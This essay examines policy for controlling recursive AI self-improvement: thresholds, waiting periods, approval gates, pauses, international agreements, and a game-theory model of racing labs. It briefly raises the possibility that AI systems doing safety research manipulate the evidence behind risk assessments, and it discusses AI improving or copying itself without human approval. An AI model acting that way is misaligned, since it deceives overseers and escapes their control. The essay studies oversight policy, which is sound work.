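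OpenAI set different thresholds in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. A model reached the "High" level for self-improvement if it helped as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. "Critical" meant fully automated AI research. One sign would be a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, four weeks), sustained for several months. OpenAI committed to halting further development at the Critical level until it had worked out what safeguards would be adequate.

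A halt does block further changes, but this one comes very late. If a new generation arrived every four weeks, a review that took 16 weeks, as METR's review of Anthropic's risk report did, would describe a model four generations old by the time it was finished.

A law based on such thresholds would also have to distinguish recursive self-improvement from ordinary programming with AI tools, which already accounts for most of the code at the leading laboratories. Krystal Jackson takes up this question in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, and asks which configurations call for stronger safeguards. The institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes broad agreement that such systems need a new kind of oversight, but no consensus about what kind.

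### A two-week wait

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed a federal law with five elements, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. After training a model that advances the frontier, a company would have to wait before using it for research on future models. Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, citing Reuters, gives the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has since gone slightly beyond monitoring by adopting a 14-day wait for itself as an experiment.

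Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put these numbers into a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model during the wait, and it is only slightly worse than the new one. These results come from a single forecasting model and depend on very uncertain forecasts, but the mechanism is convincing. It fits Burtsev's finding that a delay slows the amplification of improvements without ending it.

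Amodei had hoped that pacing might provide an extra year or two. The 14-day waiting period falls far short of that, though it is only one of the five elements. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about it. If self-improvement needed six more generations of models to reach a critical level, which Häggström calls an optimistic assumption, the waits would total 12 weeks.

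A waiting period also differs from an approval gate because it ends on a fixed date, whatever the supervisors have found. The shop's staff need two days to check a new version, so a two-day wait gives them enough time. But the version goes live on the third day even if they have found that it pays forged claims. Anthropic's other recent delay is more like a gate. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company has put off the main training of its next models by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. The weakness is that Anthropic itself decides whether the improvements are enough.

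Still, a six-week delay can set a company back in a close race, and Anthropic accepted one without a law requiring it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz had concluded from the October filing that the company would not slow down on its own, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if it did not achieve recursive self-improvement. The delay suggests that the first conclusion was a little too pessimistic, but the second is a reason not to expect such delays to become long.

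### The case for stopping

Häggström compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 does not solve the problem if the driver does not know where the edge is. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then trying very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, Lifland would resume as slowly as possible without losing. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, made a narrower request in September. Its response to a joint statement by heads of state, *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), called for immediate limits on the use of recursive self-improvement.

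Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the world would lose or postpone great benefits, and he believes people can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The first objection is the best, and Lifland largely accepts it, which is why the proposal includes negotiation and a fallback. Lifland's main disagreement with Amodei (2026) is over how much time safety needs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei thought a year or two of extra work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. If a year or two is enough, the United States might manage alone, but otherwise a purely American slowdown would end before the work is finished. Nobody has evidence that settles this, because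 it requires forecasting how long an unsolved research problem will take.

Amodei also argues that a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones, whereas they can learn a lot from today's. This is plausible, but it does not count against a pause now, since researchers could keep studying today's models during one.

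### A signature for every successor

A less drastic proposal lets development continue but requires a person to approve each new generation. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing as the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The restriction covers building new systems of similar or greater ability.

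Approving changes before they take effect is attractive because it requires very few decisions. A laboratory that trains a new frontier model every two months needs six approvals a year, and reviewers can spend weeks on each. The developer also has to show that the successor is safe, whereas at present outsiders have to show that it is not.

Each signature covers a very large batch of changes to code, data and training methods. A successor model might contain 1,000 of them. If each had a 1% chance of a serious hidden fault, the model would almost certainly contain at least one fault, so the person signing could not honestly certify that there were none. They could certify that the model as a whole passed demanding tests, and that people can contain and withdraw it if a fault is found later. That assurance is useful if the signer can judge the evidence. Anthropic's policy acknowledges that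 by this stage AI systems may be doing much of the research behind a risk assessment, and that developers should consider the possibility that the systems have manipulated the evidence.

If an official signs every application within the hour, others have in effect already made the decision. Refusing one application in ten would be some evidence that the review was working. The official's independence therefore matters more than the signature, and the FDA is a reasonable model in that respect because a company cannot approve its own application.

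The British government has moved some way in this direction. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for urgent international agreement on four guardrails (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham wants to agree a "Manchester Compact" on this basis while Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

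None of these principles yet requires a laboratory to get approval before it trains or deploys a successor. The G20 is a sensible place to start because both the United States and China belong to it. But a year of negotiation is a long time if laboratories make two years of progress in that time.

### Leaving the pace to developers

In the United States, developers mostly set their own pace. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that President Donald Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. A reasonable argument for this is that developers know their systems best and can change a rule within days, whereas a statute might fix a threshold that turns out to measure the wrong thing. Anthropic itself says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a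 line. Amodei argues that good practices also spread through competition for staff. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and he says those companies soon take more interest in it.

Anthropic issued the first version of its policy in September 2023 and the ninth in July 2026, and five of the nine came in 2026 alone. An earlier version committed the company to reducing its own models' risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The third major revision, in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic has openly explained its reasons, which may be good, but it was able to loosen its own limit just as the pressure on it grew, which the operator of a licensed nuclear plant cannot do.

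Scepticism about self-improvement also gives developers some support, since a law to restrain it would be a mistake if the talk of it is mostly promotion. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that METR's heavily redacted findings on Anthropic appeared shortly before the company's stock-market debut. It is fair to distrust a company's account of its own progress in those circumstances, but that is a reason to let outsiders see more and hardly a reason to let the company judge alone.

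### Competition and verification

Vincent Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that people lack even a clear framework for thinking about where recursive self-improvement would lead. He analyses the decision to start it as a game in which another party faces the same choice. A made-up example shows why the size of the danger matters so much in this kind of game.

Two laboratories can each start or wait. If both wait or both start, each gets 50. If only one starts, it gets 80 and the other gets 10. But each start carries a separate risk of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing.

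With a risk of 20%, starting is the better choice whatever the rival does. If the rival waits, starting yields 64 on average and waiting yields 50. If the rival starts, the averages are 32 and 8. Both therefore start and average 32, although each would have received 50 if both had waited. An agreement to wait would hold only if cheating carried a penalty.

At a risk of 50%, starting alone yields 40, which is less than both laboratories get by waiting, so a laboratory that trusts its rival to wait will wait too. If the rival starts, joining in yields 12.5 and waiting yields 5. On average, waiting yields more for a laboratory that is at least 43% sure its rival will wait. At a risk of 40%, it has to be 86% sure. In this range, the laboratories can both wait without any threat of punishment, but each needs good information about the other. It is harder to get laboratories to wait if they disagree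 about the risk, because one that puts it at 20% will start whatever its rival does.

Embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee, could provide the information. Amodei regards them as the key to verifying any promise about pace, and compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic has begun working with some. An evaluator with access to usage records could check fairly easily whether researchers had used a new model during its first 14 days. Judging whether a successor was safe enough to approve would be far harder, so the promises that are easiest to verify may well achieve the least.

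There are far fewer existing arrangements to build on between countries. Amodei leaves coordination with authoritarian governments to the last step of his plan and admits that checking their compliance would be difficult. The White House has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China. The two governments could use a hotline to report an accident, but it would not show either of them whether the other's laboratories were waiting for approval.
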